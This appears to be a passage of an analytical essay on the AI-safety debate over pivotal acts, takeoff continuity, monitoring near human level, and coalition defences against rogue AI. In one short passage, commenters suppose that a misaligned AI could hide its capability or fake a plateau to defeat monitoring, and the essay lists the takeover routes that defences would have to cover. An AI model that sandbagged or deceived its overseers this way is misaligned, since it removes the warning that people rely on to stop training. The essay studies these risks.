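The timing condition assumes that somebody starts the process early enough, which is easier if there is some warning of dangerous AI. In the comments on Critch's June post, Bensinger argued about this with a commenter, apparently the AI researcher Jan Kulveit. The commenter suggested that they disagreed because they made different assumptions about continuity (see Section 4).

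Bensinger expected new kinds of AI to be far more general than old ones, expected individual systems to gain abilities in jumps, and thought that most hope lay in a sudden rescue. The commenter noticed that these beliefs need not go together, and thought they agreed with one another more often than chance would explain. He suspected that they all came from a taste for sharp changes, which people pick up over a lifetime of mathematics and science and which guides them toward certain arguments. He added that this didn't make the arguments wrong.

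Bensinger rejected the diagnosis, saying his views came from particular facts about intelligence. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones too, because the problems are so alike. Similarly, people never evolved a special ability for chemistry, but whatever lets them do physics also lets them do chemistry. He therefore expected that once someone invents an AI with this general ability, it will work in many fields at once. He added that inventions arrive at particular times and need not be continuous with earlier ones, just as a washing machine is not continuous with a chariot.

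Bensinger explained the correlation by arguing that if AGI is a sudden and very dangerous invention, people will have to act fast or die. A belief in sudden danger therefore leads to a belief in sudden rescue, and the two need not come from a shared taste. This answers the charge of bias well, but the need for speed is a weaker argument for a single act. Inspectors already working under a treaty could also respond quickly, so sudden danger favours whatever is ready beforehand, whether or not that is one laboratory. Bensinger also assumes that there is a quick way to end the danger.

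*Continuity Assumptions*, a post from the same month that appears to be Kulveit's, gives the other side in more detail. It distinguishes a true cliff from a slope that only looks like one from a distance. On a slope, there are intermediate systems that are moderately general, perhaps slightly superhuman at something, and still bad at deceiving people or planning how to kill everyone. Developers could test such a system constantly for signs of deception, learn from its clumsy attempts, and stop training when the results got worse. Those attempts would also persuade more people that the danger was real. By the time AI was very powerful, politics might have changed so much that today's pessimism about governments no longer applied.

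Commenters replied that very fast continuous growth might be no better than a sudden jump. One imagined an algorithm that starts from nothing, reaches the level of a small child after one day of training, and reaches superintelligence after the second. Nobody would benefit from that growth being continuous. The commenter actually expected the process to take a year or two, which he thought people would waste, and said that 30 years would be different. The post's author answered that even in the fast case, developers could choose to stop near the human level if they had been monitoring the AI's progress. That works only if the AI doesn't hide how capable it is, and another commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau.

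This part of the dispute is about the timing condition. If a continuous change takes less time than people need to respond, it has the same effect as a jump. A jump might do little harm if people had prepared for it ten years earlier. Continuity helps a process mainly because it lets people see that *H* is running out.

It may not do even that. A reviewer of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky suggested a way for smooth progress to surprise everyone. Suppose capability *x* grows in proportion to its own square, so that each improvement makes the next one faster. The curve is then a hyperbola, which climbs slowly and then shoots up towards infinity at a definite date. The reviewer proposed that AI progress could follow the higher of two such curves, one for ordinary AI help with research and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. For example, with time *t* in years:

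ordinary help: *x* = 10 / (10 − *t*)

self-improvement: *x* = 1 / (5 − *t*)

At the start, the second curve is at 0.2 and the first is at 1, so people watching the best systems see only the first. The curves meet after about 4.4 years. Just before they meet, the visible trend puts the explosion more than five and a half years away, but just afterward it is less than seven months away. Capability grows continuously, but its growth rate increases tenfold when the curves meet, and a coalition that planned by the old trend would have five years less than it expected. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such a surprise is possible, not that it is likely.

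The same reviewer thought pivotal acts make most sense if takeoff is fast. One developer would then have transformative AI while nobody else was close, and whatever that AI did would decide the future. That seems right, and it explains why people who expect slow takeoff find the idea strange. But fast takeoff also makes the act more dangerous for the developer, because they get little experience with slightly weaker versions of the same AI.

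Even if progress is continuous, the ability to dominate could also come before the ability to prevent, as Yudkowsky claims and a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* pointed out. In that case, slower progress would make the dangerous interval between the two longer.

The post's author replied by proposing to give up pivotal acts and aim for a path on which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter agreed this would be desirable but doubted it was realistic, because people would need defences against nanomachines, plagues, attacks on power grids, tricks that start a nuclear war, and other threats. Each defence would have to be ready before a rogue AI could exploit the weakness, and some may be harder to build than the attack. Lawful defenders also face limits that a rogue AI does not. For example, an army probably won't give even a friendly AI full access to the computers that control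 its nuclear weapons.

The commenter thought people would probably survive if one defence failed, unless it was the one against nanomachines. If there are six defences and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all six are ready is 53%, and the chance that no more than one is missing is 89%. At 70% each, those chances fall to 12% and 42%. These figures assume independence, so they are much less informative if the same political failure could delay all the defences.

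### Technical and political ability

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* proposed a trade-off that explains the disagreement differently. Its extremes, described in Section 4, are the lone genius who needs no politics and the world emperor who needs no AI. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Critch disagree mostly about which of the two abilities people can realistically get more of.

The commenter concluded that people should use the weakest AI that can do the job, just as a phone app should have no more permissions than it needs, because a weaker and less general AI is easier to align and test. He also expected every alignment method to fail on a powerful enough AI, though a method may still let people safely use a somewhat stronger AI than they otherwise could.

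Political work can therefore make alignment easier. If more governments agree to a plan, it can rely on a weaker AI, which developers have a better chance of aligning. A laboratory that gives up on persuading anyone has to align a stronger AI in less time.

The commenter thought a shock such as Covid-19 doesn't make officials smarter, though it may change what they care about. Somebody who already knew the people at the drug regulator, and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready, could have got approval much faster. Similar preparation shortens *D* for a process, because governments that have agreed before a warning on how to inspect data centres would have less to negotiate after it.

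However, a small gap in consent could require much more capability. If countries with 90% of the world's advanced chips join a coalition, it can inspect their data centres without advanced AI. But the remaining 10% might belong to a nuclear-armed state that refuses to join, and the coalition would then need either the power to overcome that state or something to offer it. Smaller gaps matter too. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for hacking risk reportedly don't yet cover open models.

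Another commenter suspected that the pessimism about regulation came partly from the libertarian background of some founders of the AI safety field. That may be true, but the pessimists could still be right about governments, and the history of virology policy is some evidence that they are.

### Which inferences hold

The sound part of Yudkowsky's case is that a laboratory must be able to withstand states if it has no government's consent and they will resist it by force. Such a laboratory therefore needs vastly superhuman AI if nothing less can defeat the world's armed forces.

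A coalition of states could enforce MIRI's treaty without such an AI, so the AI capability needed for prevention depends on who is doing the preventing.

A single laboratory wouldn't own enough human-level AIs to protect humanity, even if AIs at that level are capable enough to defeat it. A government that controlled most of the world's chips might come closer, but it would be acting with the powers of a state.

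A low dominance threshold makes a unilateral act less feasible for one laboratory, but it does not prove that the act is unnecessary. A coalition might still be too slow, and then nobody could prevent the disaster. People who reject the act because they believe in human-level collectives still need a process that fits within *H* + *L*.

Whether any process fits depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, how closely careless developers will follow, and how fast frightened governments can move, all of which are disputed. The follower data suggest a short lag, which hurts both a late process and a unilateral act. The data don't determine *H*, which matters much more than the lag for any process that takes several years.

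Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion that the first holder *must* act needs one more step. Let *r* be the chance of extinction if the laboratory holds back, *q* the chance that its own AI kills everyone if it acts, and *s* the chance that an act which doesn't kill everyone succeeds in stopping the others. If a failed act leaves the risk from the others unchanged, acting lowers the total risk only if:

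*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*r* < *r*

Suppose the act has a 50% chance of working (*s*). If *r* is 90%, the laboratory should act as long as its chance of killing everyone by doing so is below about 82%. If *r* is 50%, the limit is 33%, and if *r* is 20%, it is 11%. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is very likely without a rescue, tolerates risks in a pivotal act that someone more optimistic would find unacceptable.

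The formula leaves out war, tyranny and all other harms short of extinction, which count against acting. It also treats *r* as fixed, but *r* depends on what everyone else is doing. If Critch is right that planning an act frightens rivals into taking more risks, the plan raises *r* and so makes the act look more necessary. A process that is making progress lowers *r*, which also lowers the risk a laboratory could justify taking alone.
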